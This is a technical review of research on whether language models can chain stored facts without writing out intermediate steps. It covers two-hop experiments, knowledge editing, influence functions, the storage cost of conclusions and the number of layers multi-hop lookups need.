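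An ordinary eight-layer transformer, a looped transformer and another recent looped design never answered more than 1.2% of these questions correctly, whichever loss the researchers used. The looped transformer's failure seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues' success, but their training data had 7.2 two-hop examples for each practised fact, while this experiment had two. Doubling the number to four did not help. Balesni and colleagues' training data had only one two-hop fact for every two atomic facts in the chains it demonstrated, so a shortage of examples may also have contributed to their negative result.

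Zhang and Chen therefore designed Baton, a family of looped networks. After the first pass, a Baton network decodes its prediction of the bridge entity and writes that entity's ordinary embedding into a slot. The second pass reads the slot as though the name had been in the text. When trained only on answers, two of the three versions reached 98% to 100% accuracy and stayed in that range.

Success depended heavily on the form in which the network received the bridge entity. When the researchers wrote the raw activations into the slot instead of the decoded embedding, no run scored above 3%, even though the network still identified the correct bridge entity for at least 99.9% of the questions. This is consistent with the suspicion that an entity represented as an output is hard to use as an input.

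The researchers then trained the same networks on every token, and one of the two successful versions failed completely. That version computes the bridge entity at the second "'s" in "a's mother's birthplace", but next-token training requires that position to predict "birthplace". When the researchers removed only this prediction from the loss, accuracy peaked at 93% and then fell to 6%.

The other successful version computes the bridge entity in a separate stream of activations that has no prediction to make. Its accuracy rose to an average of 78% and then declined to 49%. Part of this could be due to the accidents of a finite training set. After "a's mother's", any of ten relations could follow, but the training data contains only some of them, and a network can lower its loss by memorising which. Zhang and Chen separated this effect by splitting the gradient for each predicted token into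 three parts:

q − e = (q − p_ref) + (p_ref − p_train) + (p_train − e)

Here q is the network's set of probabilities for the next token, and e has a 1 for the token that actually follows and a 0 for every other. The vector p_train gives the frequencies in the training data, and p_ref gives the probabilities that treat all entities alike, so each of the ten relations gets a probability of one tenth. The first part of the sum moves the network towards these even probabilities, the second moves it towards the peculiarities of the training data, and the third is the noise from seeing one example at a time. Using p_train as the target instead of the actual next token removes the noise, and using p_ref removes both the noise and the peculiarities.

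| Training targets | Highest accuracy | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Every token, as usual | 78% | 49% |
| Every token, without the noise | 93% | 73% |
| Every token, without the noise or the peculiarities | 93% | 58% |
| Only the answer | 99% | 99% |

Each row is an average over six runs. Removing the noise helped, but the decline remained even without anything specific to the training data. In that case, learning to predict the words *before* the answer in two-hop sentences causes the decline. When the researchers also dropped those predictions, accuracy stayed at 99% or above in every run.

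During the decline, the network still answered every question about a single fact, and in 17 of 18 runs it identified the right bridge entity for at least 86% of the two-hop questions. Giving it the correct bridge entity raised accuracy by at most 18 percentage points, so the loss is again in the second lookup. Zhang and Chen do not know how predicting the earlier words damages that lookup. Their networks are tiny, with no more than 6.6 million weights, and every sentence follows one of two templates. Llama was also trained on every token and can still join an invented fact to a real one some of the time, so the decline can't be universal. Still, researchers who train a network only on answers may overestimate how long this ability lasts.

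### Joining facts that are in the prompt

A model could fail at two-hop questions because retrieving the facts from memory is hard or because joining them is hard. Putting the facts in the prompt removes the need for retrieval, so it tests how easily the model can join them, though it doesn't test out-of-context reasoning.

Small and medium-sized models don't join two facts even when the prompt states both. In Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu trained 64 models, with up to 8 billion weights each, on one or two trillion tokens of filtered web text. Each seven-sentence test prompt gave the birth years of three people, said that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them, and asked when one of those others was born. Picking one of the three years at random would be right 33.3% of the time.

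Nearly all the models scored within five points of that. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, and most of their advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text separated the sentences. Yet every model in the main comparison scored at least 99% when a short prompt stated the birth year outright. Other wordings and other attributes, such as cities and colleges, gave similar results.

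Llama 3 8B combined facts from its prompt in Balesni and colleagues' test, and Llama 2 13B did so almost perfectly in Hu and colleagues' experiments. Differences in training probably explain why Allen-Zhu's models did worse. Allen-Zhu tested them straight after pretraining, while Balesni and colleagues used a version of Llama 3 that its developer had further trained to follow instructions, and put 20 worked examples in the prompt. Allen-Zhu's 8-billion-weight models were also trained on about a fifteenth as much text as Llama 3.1 8B. So models of this size can learn to join two facts in a prompt, but they barely begin to learn this from a trillion tokens of ordinary text. Allen-Zhu recommends adding simple two-hop examples early in pretraining, before a model's internal patterns of computation have formed.

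### How well the largest models do with real facts

The models people use are much larger, and researchers can't easily retrain them on invented facts. So researchers mostly test these models on real facts, where a model can get the right answer without joining two facts.

The simplest way for a model to answer a two-hop question is to have memorised the answer from a page that states it outright. This is hard to rule out for questions about famous people, because they appear on so many pages and nobody can search a full pretraining corpus for every possible phrasing. Larger models memorise more of these answers, so scores can rise with model size even if reasoning does not improve.

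A model can also guess the answer from part of the question. For example, the answer to "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" is the United States, because she was born in 1984 and that year's Games were in Los Angeles. A model that only associates an American actress with America gets this right without recalling any year.

A shortcut-free evaluation tries to exclude both. It uses pairs of facts that are unlikely to occur together in any document and drops questions that the model can answer when part of the question is missing. It also counts only questions where the model knows each fact on its own, because a model that doesn't know when Johansson was born can fail the question even if it is able to join facts.

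Balesni and colleagues applied the second and third of these precautions to a large existing set of real two-hop questions. They tested models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Qwen families, up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 from early 2025. All of them did much better with a chain of thought, though the gap may be narrower for larger models. Without a chain of thought, many models scored zero on most types of question and did well on a few. The researchers warn that the models may have memorised even these correct answers, since the filter detects answers guessed from half a question but not memorised answers to the whole question.

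Later models did better on questions whose answers are much harder to memorise. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, introduced questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. He died at 86, so the answer is radon, and very few documents probably connect Tesla with radon. The models had to answer immediately.

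| Model | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 31% | 7% |

Both models date from 2025, and both companies have since released stronger ones. The newer models may not all be better at this, because Opus 4 outperformed its successor, Opus 4.5.

Tests on real facts can't rule out memorisation as firmly as tests on invented ones, but memorisation is unlikely to explain a score of 60% on questions this contrived. The three-hop scores are also roughly what we would expect if a model made each of the two required joins separately and sometimes failed. If Gemini 3 Pro makes each join 60% of the time, it should answer 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of three-hop questions correctly, and it answered 34%. The same calculation predicts about 10% for Opus 4, which answered 7%.

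## Does the inference happen during training or only when the question is asked?

A correct answer does not show when a model worked it out. When Gemini 3 Pro names radon as the element whose atomic number is Tesla's age at death, it may have combined two facts after reading the question, or it may have linked Tesla to radon during pretraining, even if no training document makes that link.

### The two-model test

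In his 2023 talk, Evans proposed a test he described as "filling in the logical blanks". Researchers would train one model, M1, on documents stating that A implies B, that B implies C, and that A implies C. They would train another, M2, on only the first two statements. If M2 derived the missing statement during training, its answers and internal representations should resemble M1's when the models are asked about that statement.

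Evans described only this resemblance, but the two mechanisms also lead to more specific predictions, which researchers could test with the techniques used on grokked networks.

| What researchers do to M2 | If it derived "A implies C" in training | If it composes when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Decode its middle layers during the question | B need not appear | B appears |
| Replace the activations for B with those for another item | The answer stays C | The answer changes |
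| Later teach it that B implies D instead of C | The answer stays C | The answer becomes D |

Before using M1 as a standard, researchers would have to show that it looks up "A implies C" as a single fact. Wang and colleagues' grokked network was trained on many inferred facts, yet it ended up computing them from the atomic facts. M1 could do the same, in which case M2 would resemble it even though neither model had stored the conclusion.

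Nobody appears to have published results from the full test. Balesni and colleagues came close to running the behavioural half, since their training data stated the conclusion for some chains and only the premises for others. For the chains with only premises, the loss on the right answer was at chance level, so the models had neither derived the conclusion during training nor composed it when asked. The reversal curse is a similar failure with a single premise. Neither result can show when a model makes an inference, because the models failed to make it.

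### Variables that never appear together

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, ran a similarly structured experiment with probabilities in place of logical statements. They built random Bayesian networks, in which arrows between variables show direct influence. Each network had 100 variables with values of 0 or 1. A training sample listed the values of a few variables that were close together in the network, in lines such as "X17=0". The researchers chose 25 pairs of variables that were strongly related but not directly connected, and made sure no sample contained both members of a pair.

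They then gave a trained model the value of one variable in such a pair and asked for the probability that the other was 1. Suppose A influences C only through B. The correct calculation adds up the possibilities for B:

P(C | A) = sum over the values of B of P(C | B) × P(B | A)

If B matches A 90% of the time and C matches B 90% of the time, C matches A with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The training samples are enough to calculate this, although none shows A next to C.

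The researchers proved that an idealised learner won't do the calculation by itself. They considered a chain of variables and a loss that rewards fitting the samples but also pulls every prediction towards 0.5. For neighbouring variables, the best predictions under this loss lie between the true probability and 0.5. For variables that never appear together, only the pull remains, so the learner answers 0.5. Going through B gives a better estimate. Suppose the true probability for each step is 0.9 and the pull lowers it to 0.82. Combining the two steps then gives about 0.70, which is much closer than 0.5 to the true answer, also 0.82. The proof leaves out any implicit bias from gradient descent, so the researchers also had to test real networks.

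The researchers trained small transformers, with 33 million weights, on ten such networks and compared several ways of answering. A model could answer immediately or first write out values for intermediate variables, which either the researchers or the model selected. For the methods with intermediate variables, they averaged ten attempts.

For related pairs that had appeared together in local samples, immediate answers were close to the true probabilities, typically missing by about six percentage points (a mean squared error of 0.003 or 0.004). For the withheld pairs, immediate answers improved quickly, then plateaued. Answers that went through intermediate variables matched the true probabilities very closely after about 120 million tokens of training. The immediate answers never became as accurate, even though training continued to 922 million tokens.

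Writing out irrelevant variables did not help, so the extra text alone did not produce the improvement. The models were also good at choosing their own steps. In 70% of cases, the variables they wrote out captured all of the influence that the known variable had on the target. When the researchers grouped variables in the samples by the wrong network, so that neighbours in the text were barely related, the figure was 34%.

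This is strong evidence that training does not routinely fill in what the data implies, because the models knew the links almost perfectly and had hundreds of millions of further tokens in which to combine them. It is also evidence that ten layers were not enough to do the whole calculation when the question was asked. Even learning the relations directly was slow. A model trained on samples with nearly all the variables, and with no pairs withheld, needed about 650 million tokens before its immediate answers were as accurate as the step-by-step answers of a locally trained model after about 200 million.

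Even the immediate answers suggest that models trained on properly local samples had learned something about the withheld pairs. Prystawski and colleagues suggest that when models can't work out the relation, they fall back on how often the target variable is 1 overall. This fits the models trained on wrongly grouped samples, whose immediate answers had a mean squared distance of only 0.02 to 0.03 from this base rate. For the models trained on local samples, the distance was about 0.115, not far below the 0.134 for answers reached through the ideal intermediate variables, though part of it may reflect confident mistakes. The experiment doesn't show whether these models learned about the withheld pairs in training or combined the links when asked.

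### Where a new fact goes, and what uses it

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, examined a model's internals in a case where the inference succeeds. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B, an open model with 32 layers, on invented facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo", and tested whether it would complete "The people in the city John Doe is from speak" with "Japanese". In another dataset, the invented fact was needed for the second step of the inference. The model learned the name of an invented mayor of Tokyo and had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple.

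They sorted the model's components into three roles and devised a measurement for each:

- An *informative* component stores the new fact. If researchers put only this component's fine-tuned weights into the original model, the right answer becomes more likely.
- A *downstream* component turns the stored fact into its consequence. It keeps its original weights, but it helps the answer once it receives the input that it would get in the fine-tuned model.
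- An *upstream* component prepares the query. Removing its output does more harm when the later layers have their fine-tuned weights.

For the question about John Doe's language, the informative components, which held the new fact, were mostly in the early and middle layers, at the tokens of his name. Late layers at the end of the question then mapped Tokyo to Japanese. For the question about the mayor, early and middle layers mapped the temple to Tokyo, and late layers held the new fact.

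To check this, the researchers froze some of the layers during fine-tuning, so the facts could only be stored in the others. The table gives the average rank of the right answer among the candidates, where 0 is the top and random guessing would give about 9.5.

| Layers frozen | John Doe's city (taught) | Tokyo's mayor (taught) | Language of John Doe's city (inferred) | Mayor of the temple's city (inferred) |
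|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All | 9.20 | 9.10 | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model could recall a taught fact perfectly wherever it was stored, but could draw the consequence only if the fact was in the right part of the network. This suggests that the model combines the facts when it answers. Two lookups in sequence need each fact to be stored where its lookup happens, whereas a separately stored conclusion such as "John Doe, Japanese" could presumably be in any layer, as the taught facts can. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* also finds that models retrieve fine-tuned facts by two routes, adding information while processing the entity's name and recalling it at the last token before the answer.

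The mayor questions also test the case that Balesni and colleagues left out, in which the first fact is real and the second is invented. Zhang and colleagues' account predicts failure here, but OLMo did far better than guessing. The account may still be right, because a good rank is easier to achieve than a correct answer, and because the consequence's rank went from 1.80 to 0.50 when the researchers forced the new fact into the late layers. Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B also did worse on the mayor questions than on the language questions, and success depended heavily on the learning rate.

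The ability to draw such consequences must come from training. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model acquires it when it is trained on a consequence of a fact it has already learned, because it can then use the stored fact to predict the text. If the consequence comes first, the model has no stored fact to use and can only memorise the sentence.

They tested this with nonsense relations. Each city was paired with an animal, so if Tokyo was paired with the tiger, the fact "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". The model learned both the fact and the implication for 80 people, and afterwards only the fact for 20 new people. It was much better at inferring the new people's animals if the earlier training had presented facts first, or mixed facts and implications, than if it had presented all the implications first. Every version repeated each statement eight times, and the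 model learned the training statements in all of them. Because the data was the same, an explanation based only on how compactly a network can store it would not predict this difference. The model that saw implications first still generalised a little, and the researchers could not identify why.

In a further experiment, Feng and colleagues took the change in weights from the phase in which the model learned the implications and added it to a copy that had learned different facts about the same people. The average rank of the animals implied by the different facts improved from 9.13 to 1.13. A weight change from learning the implications without the facts improved the rank only to 8.38. The transferred change therefore contained a general way of getting from a city to its animal. It also improved the rank of the animals implied by the original facts from 8.55 to 3.30, so the model had also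 memorised some conclusions.

### Does changing a fact change its consequences?

Knowledge editing offers another way to tell stored conclusions from computed ones. An editing method changes a model's weights so that the model gives a new answer to one factual question. The model's answers to questions that depend on that fact should also change if it works them out when asked, but not if it stored them separately.

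*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested this with chains of two to four facts. For example, if an edit changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the model's answer for the prime minister's spouse should no longer be Carrie Johnson. The table gives results for the editing methods MEND, ROME and MEMIT on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights.

| Method | Edited facts recalled | Chain questions, immediate answer | Chain questions, with a chain of thought |
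|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | – | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

The edits evidently made the new facts hard to use at all. Even with a chain of thought (last column), accuracy was at most half of what it had been before the edits. A model that recalls its edited facts should be able to write them down one at a time and reach the new answer, even if an old conclusion is also in its weights. This casts doubt on stored consequences as the explanation for the third column, although they would produce similar results.

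*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests whether a model handles several kinds of consequence of an edited fact. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the model should change its answer about the profession of Prince's sibling, but not its answer about his mother. The researchers counted only edits that had worked and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Average accuracy was between 38% and 66%. LLaMA 7B scored 29 points higher when the researchers left the weights alone and stated the new fact in the prompt than when they edited the weights with ROME, so the model could often draw the consequences of a fact it had just read.

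They classified 200 failures of ROME for each of three models. Only 20.5% to 27% were the old answer. In 31% to 45% of cases the model avoided answering, with phrases such as "a mystery", and the rest were other wrong answers or unrelated text. If the models had stored the consequences of the original facts, most failures should have been old answers. But the old-answer share probably understates how often consequences failed to update, because some of the questions ask about facts that should not change. The old answer is correct for those, so it can't count as a failure.

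One pattern does suggest that models store consequences separately. After ROME edited facts about random, mostly obscure entities in GPT-J, the model correctly answered 53.8% of questions about logically related facts, such as whether a sibling relation also holds in the other direction. For popular entities, it correctly answered only 5.5%. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular entities have more related facts to update. Pretraining text also states many more facts about famous families, in both directions, so a model would have learned those consequences by reading them. If the model still gives the old answer after an edit, that shows it had stored the consequence, but not that it had derived it. *ChainEdit* (2025), which uses logical rules to extend edits to related facts, calls these logically related facts the hardest category.

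### Stale answers without stored conclusions

A model can give an outdated answer even if it works out that answer only when asked. The best evidence comes from a preprint, *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026), which tested Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 7 or 8 billion weights. After fine-tuning on a new fact, such as a change of citizenship, the models recalled it at least 97% of the time. But they correctly answered only about 30% of 213 questions that depended on such facts, such as who the head of state of the person's country is. Before fine-tuning, they had answered 51% to 54% of the same questions correctly.

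Shi measured which country the network represented at the end of a phrase like "the country she is a citizen of". At layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5, the activations were closer to the new country than to the old one in 23% of the questions before the edit and only 38% after it. The model could name the new country, but the second lookup usually still started from activations closer to the old one.

Shi then replaced these activations with the original model's activations for the new country. On fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions, Qwen2.5's accuracy rose from less than 30% to about 55%. When Shi inserted activations for the old country or an unrelated one, accuracy was at most 20%. If the model had been looking up a stored conclusion, changing the bridge entity should have made little difference. This is good evidence that the model composes its answer when asked, and that the edit failed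 to reach the part of the model that does this.

Based on this finding, Shi added a term to the loss that pulls the activations for "the country she is a citizen of" towards those for the new country. Qwen2.5 then answered 71% of the two-hop questions correctly, although training included none. The two bridge losses that Balesni and colleagues had tried gave 26% and 29% in the same test. Shi's explanation is that these earlier losses train the network to represent the country as a word to output or as a raw input word, and the second lookup needs neither.

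Other recent work also finds that a model can recall a fact without being able to build on it. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) reports that writing an edit into several layers instead of one raised scores on two-hop questions by 15.5 points, as Feng and colleagues' results would suggest. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes "active" facts, which support new inferences, from "inert" ones, which a model can only recall. Facts were more likely to be active if a linear function could easily read them from the network before fine-tuning, and this was a better predictor than how well the model recalled them.

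When an edit does change a model's answers about the consequences of the edited fact, that does not prove composition either. Suppose that learning "John Doe lives in Tokyo" makes the network's representation of John Doe more like its representation of Tokyo, which already carries information about Japanese. The same update then also changes the model's answer about which language he speaks. One could say that the conclusion was reached during training, or that the later layers compute it when the question is asked. Huang and colleagues' one-layer network clearly stores the conclusion in advance, but a deep network may store anything from a bare premise to a nearly finished answer. In Treutlein and colleagues' experiments with hidden functions, the model identified the function during fine-tuning and presumably inverted it only when asked.

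### Tracing an answer back to its documents

Influence functions approach the problem from the training data. They estimate how a model's answer would change if a particular document had counted for slightly more in training, without training the model again. For a document d and a question q with its answer, the estimate is

influence of d on q ≈ ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

Here ∇L(d) and ∇L(q) are the gradients of the loss on the document and on the answer, and H describes how the slope of the training loss changes with the weights. A positive value means giving the document more weight in training would make the answer more likely. Grosse and colleagues (2023) applied the method to language models in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* and independently found the reversal curse.

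The method can help distinguish memorised answers from inferred ones. If the most influential documents for the radon question were a biography of Tesla and a periodic table, the model probably combined two facts. If the top document was a quiz page that pairs Tesla with radon, the model probably memorised the answer. Researchers can also calculate influence separately for different parts of the network, which is closely related to Feng and colleagues' measure for informative components.

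Without H, the formula reduces to the product of two gradients, which gives the immediate effect of a single training step:

change in the loss on q ≈ −η × ∇L(q)ᵀ ∇L(d)

*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) uses a similar comparison of gradients to study which other facts change when one fact is edited. Training on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" makes "Japanese" a more likely answer to the language question only if the gradients for the two facts point in broadly the same direction.

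Neither calculation shows when the model reasons. If the model works out the answer only when asked, its gradient on the language question passes through the weights that store John Doe's city, so the document about Tokyo has a large influence. The influence would also be large if training had already stored his language as a consequence of that document.

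## Why would complex multi-step questions be much harder?

To answer a multi-step question without writing out the intermediate steps, a model must either have the conclusion stored in its weights or compute it in a single forward pass. Longer chains of facts make both harder, because each added step multiplies the number of conclusions to store, and a forward pass has a fixed number of layers in which to look facts up.

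### The cost of storing every conclusion

The invented world in Wang and colleagues' grokking experiment had 2,000 entities, with 20 facts about each. Each fact leads to another entity, which has 20 facts of its own, so every extra hop multiplies the number of conclusions by 20. Naming one of the 2,000 entities takes about 11 bits of information (log₂ 2,000).

The number of weights this requires depends on how densely a network can store facts, which Allen-Zhu and Li measured in 2024. They trained networks from scratch on biographies of invented people, choosing almost every attribute at random so that no fact could be inferred from another. They then used each network's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits needed to store what it had learned. After enough training, networks of many shapes and sizes stored about 2 bits per weight.

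| Hops | Conclusions | Bits, at 11 per conclusion | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the atomic facts) | 40,000 | 440,000 | 220,000 |
| 2 | 800,000 | 8.8 million | 4.4 million |
| 3 | 16 million | 176 million | 88 million |
| 4 | 320 million | 3.5 billion | 1.8 billion |
| 5 | 6.4 billion | 70 billion | 35 billion |

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. The five-hop conclusions about 2,000 invented entities would take up five times as much.

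A different capacity estimate would not change this result much. The figure of 2 bits per parameter applies to facts that appear about 1,000 times in training, and it falls to 1 bit for facts that appear 100 times. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of 3.6 bits and gives a range of 2 to 4. At 1 to 4 bits, storing the five-hop conclusions would take 18 to 70 billion parameters, and a sixth hop would multiply that by 20 again. The same paper cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. The stated facts about the real world could therefore fill a very large model before it stored any conclusions.

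All these figures assume that the network stores each conclusion separately, as if the conclusions were unrelated. The facts in Allen-Zhu and Li's data were unrelated by design, but here anyone who has the 40,000 atomic facts and knows how to chain them can work out all 6.4 billion conclusions. A plain lookup table would need the full 35 billion parameters, while a network that finds a pattern in the conclusions could use far fewer, as with the single link from Paris to French. Wang and colleagues linked their entities at random, which leaves few patterns of this kind to find.

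### Nothing in the loss picks out the useful conclusions

People will only ever ask about a tiny fraction of the billions of conclusions a model could store, and storing a few thousand useful ones would take almost none of its capacity. But training would have to select the useful ones, and the loss only measures how well the model predicts text that occurs in the training data. If no document mentions where Russ's spouse was born, making that answer easy to look up does not lower the loss.

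Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, connect this problem to old experiments on rats. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored its food and water. When the same rats later returned hungry or thirsty, they rushed to whichever they needed. They had learned where the food and water were before they needed either, which psychologists call latent learning. Lampinen and colleagues argue that networks trained by gradient descent mostly fail to learn this way.

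Lampinen and colleagues describe a training example as a text x, a cue t, such as a question, and the correct response f(x, t). A different cue t′ could apply to the same text. For example, "Plato taught Aristotle" answers both "Who did Plato teach?" and "Who taught Aristotle?" They claim that if training includes only the first question, the weights will not, in general, come to encode the answer to the second, even if the model could predict that someone might ask it and could answer it with the sentence in the prompt. Because the second question is absent from training, there is no direct pressure on the weights to make its answer available.

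They tested this with 4,096 artificial codebooks, each translating 40 input symbols into output symbols. The training documents contained full definitions of the codebooks and messages encoded with them. For some codebooks, certain symbols appeared in the definition but never in a message. The network could recite the definitions, and it could encode those symbols when the definition was in the prompt. Without the definition in the prompt, its accuracy on them was close to zero.

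A second experiment suggests that the reversal curse is harder to overcome than it seemed from tests on a few dozen invented celebrities. The researchers trained a network on 20,000 facts and on the reversed form of 19,800 of them. Some training documents also showed a fact and its reversal together. Although the training data contained ample evidence that these relations can be reversed, the network scored close to zero on the 200 reversals it had not seen.

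The failure also occurs outside text. In a third experiment, agents learned to find objects in mazes. Each maze held 20 objects, and five of them were never the target during training, although the agents often passed them. The agents were much worse at finding these five than the other 15, and some of their successes with the five could have come from exploring the maze again.

Networks did better when a conclusion resembled other things they had learned. In a dataset about categories, a network could guess that eagles have wings because other birds do. With many such associations in the data, it did fairly well even on reversals. Its accuracy dropped when the wrong answer choices were just as closely associated with the question. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that associations may also explain why models sometimes answered in German when acting as Latent AI's chatbot. If so, training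 makes typical conclusions available without anyone asking for them, but not specific ones, such as the birthplace of one person's spouse. Most conclusions from a long chain of unrelated facts are specific in this way.

### How many lookups fit into one forward pass?

Computing the answer on demand avoids both problems. The model has to store only the atomic facts, and the question determines which conclusion it derives. But each lookup in a chain has to wait for the result of the previous one.

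Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, examined how a network answers questions that take up to four hops. They trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts and on questions such as "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?" They swapped activations between questions and found that the network looked up the facts one after another in successive layers. The first bridge entity mattered most in the first layer, the second in the second and third layers, and the later ones in higher layers.

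The researchers also trained shallower networks, using as much data as the 12-layer network had needed. The table gives their accuracy on unseen questions.

| Layers | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 13% | 25% |
| 3 | 96% | 55% | 38% |
| 4 | 97% | 100% | 83% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |

These networks needed about one layer per hop, plus one. If that pattern held for longer chains, 100 lookups would take about 100 layers. Yao and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and it tested no more than four hops. The networks also performed only this task, while a general language model needs its layers for much more than looking up facts.

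Mathematicians have tried to prove that longer chains require more layers. Yao and colleagues' proof uses the order of the words in their questions. The relations come before the name, and in this kind of transformer information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The network therefore processes "the instructor of the teacher of" before it knows whom the question is about, and has to pass on a summary that works for any name. For a suitable pair of relations, a chain of k steps can have at least (3/2)^k different overall effects, so the summary must contain more than k/2 bits. The last four tokens, which hold the name and the prompt to answer, can receive at most 4pdH bits per layer. The number of layers L must then satisfy

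L ≥ k / (8pdH)

where d is the width of the network, H is the number of attention heads (separate copying channels) in each layer, and p is the number of bits in each activation.

In the formula, the required depth grows in proportion to the number of hops, but very slowly. For Yao and colleagues' network, which had d = 768 and H = 12, the denominator is about 1.2 million when p = 16, so the bound allows a single layer to handle more than a million hops. It therefore cannot explain why a two-layer network fails at three hops. The proof also assumes that where the network attends does not depend on the name in the question, and it is not known whether the result holds without this assumption.

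Other proofs have similar limits. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) shows that a single layer cannot reliably chain two lookups if there are more possible items than the layer has parameters. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends this to deeper networks without relying on any unproven conjecture. It proves that L layers cannot carry out a certain chain of L steps if

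H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where n grows with the length of the input. For two layers, the exponent is 1/256. Even if n is a million, the right-hand side is about 1.06, and the left-hand side is far larger in any real network. Such theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, and they say almost nothing about a given model and a chain of ten facts.

There is also a much faster way to follow a chain. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, proved that a number of layers proportional to log k is enough for k lookups when all the facts are in the prompt. If a well-known conjecture about parallel computing is true, it is also the minimum. The method works by doubling:

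1. At first, the position of each fact in the prompt holds the item one step ahead.
2. In the next layer, each position looks at the position of that item and copies what it holds, which is the item two steps ahead.
3. The layer after that reaches four steps ahead, and the next one eight.

Seven doublings cover 128 steps, so a chain of 100 would need about eight layers instead of 100. But the method extends the chains from every fact at once, and each fact needs its own position in the prompt for this. A question about memorised facts contains only the starting item and perhaps the relations, so most of the positions the method needs are missing. The result shows that a fixed number of layers doesn't by itself tightly limit reasoning, but for facts stored in the weights, the experiments with one lookup after another are better evidence.

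### Learning to chain facts takes more and more examples

A network with enough layers still has to learn to use them. Yao and colleagues measured how many example questions this took in a world with 500 entities and 20 relations. Every training set contained all the atomic facts. The table gives the smallest training set they tried that brought accuracy on unseen questions above 80%.

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of all questions |
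|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% |

The share of possible questions that the network must see in training falls with each hop, so it is learning something general, but the number of examples it needs grows tenfold. The improvement is abrupt. Accuracy was 6.3% after training on a million four-hop questions and 100% after training on two million. In a smaller world, larger networks with up to 770 million parameters needed as many examples as the original network, and starting from a pretrained model did not help either.

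The variety of the questions increases the number of training examples needed more than the length of the chain does. When the researchers allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions of a four-hop question, 20,000 examples were enough, the same number as for two-hop questions. The network still had to chain four facts, but the questions contained far fewer combinations of relations.

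Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, a different team from the one behind the grokking experiment, offer a theoretical reason for such costs. Their task alternates between knowledge in the weights and information in the prompt. For example, a prompt might say that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday, and ask on what day John plays. The model has to supply the fact that a quarterback plays football. In the mathematical version, both kinds of knowledge are permutations, which rearrange N items:

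answer = σ_k(π_k( … σ_2(π_2(σ_1(π_1(x)))) … ))

The prompt gives the starting item x and the permutations σ_1 to σ_k, and the network has to learn the hidden permutations π_1 to π_k from examples.

About kN log N examples contain enough information to identify the hidden permutations. However, the researchers proved that a broad class of learning methods needs a number of examples or computing steps that grows exponentially with k. These methods learn only from approximate averages over the data, which makes them a reasonable stand-in for gradient descent. They struggle because the loss doesn't reflect partial progress. If a network has learned nine of ten hidden permutations but is still guessing the tenth, its final answers are no better than guesses.

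### A chain of 100 premises

In the 100-premise version of the chain from Evans' talk, the training documents state A(1) and 99 implications, and the model has to say whether A(100) is true.

Storage is not an obstacle here. A chain of 100 statements has 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 implications from an earlier statement to a later one. The documents state 99 of them, which leaves 4,851 to derive. Identifying one of 100 statements takes fewer than 7 bits, so a network could store all the derived implications in about 17,000 parameters. The need for varied examples is also less of a problem, because the whole chain uses a single relation.

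Deriving the conclusion wouldn't take many rounds either. Joining neighbouring implications in pairs turns 99 implications into 50 longer ones, then 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and finally 1. After seven rounds and 98 joins, the result is "A(1) implies A(100)", and since A(1) is true, so is A(100). Sanford and colleagues' networks do the same doubling within a prompt.

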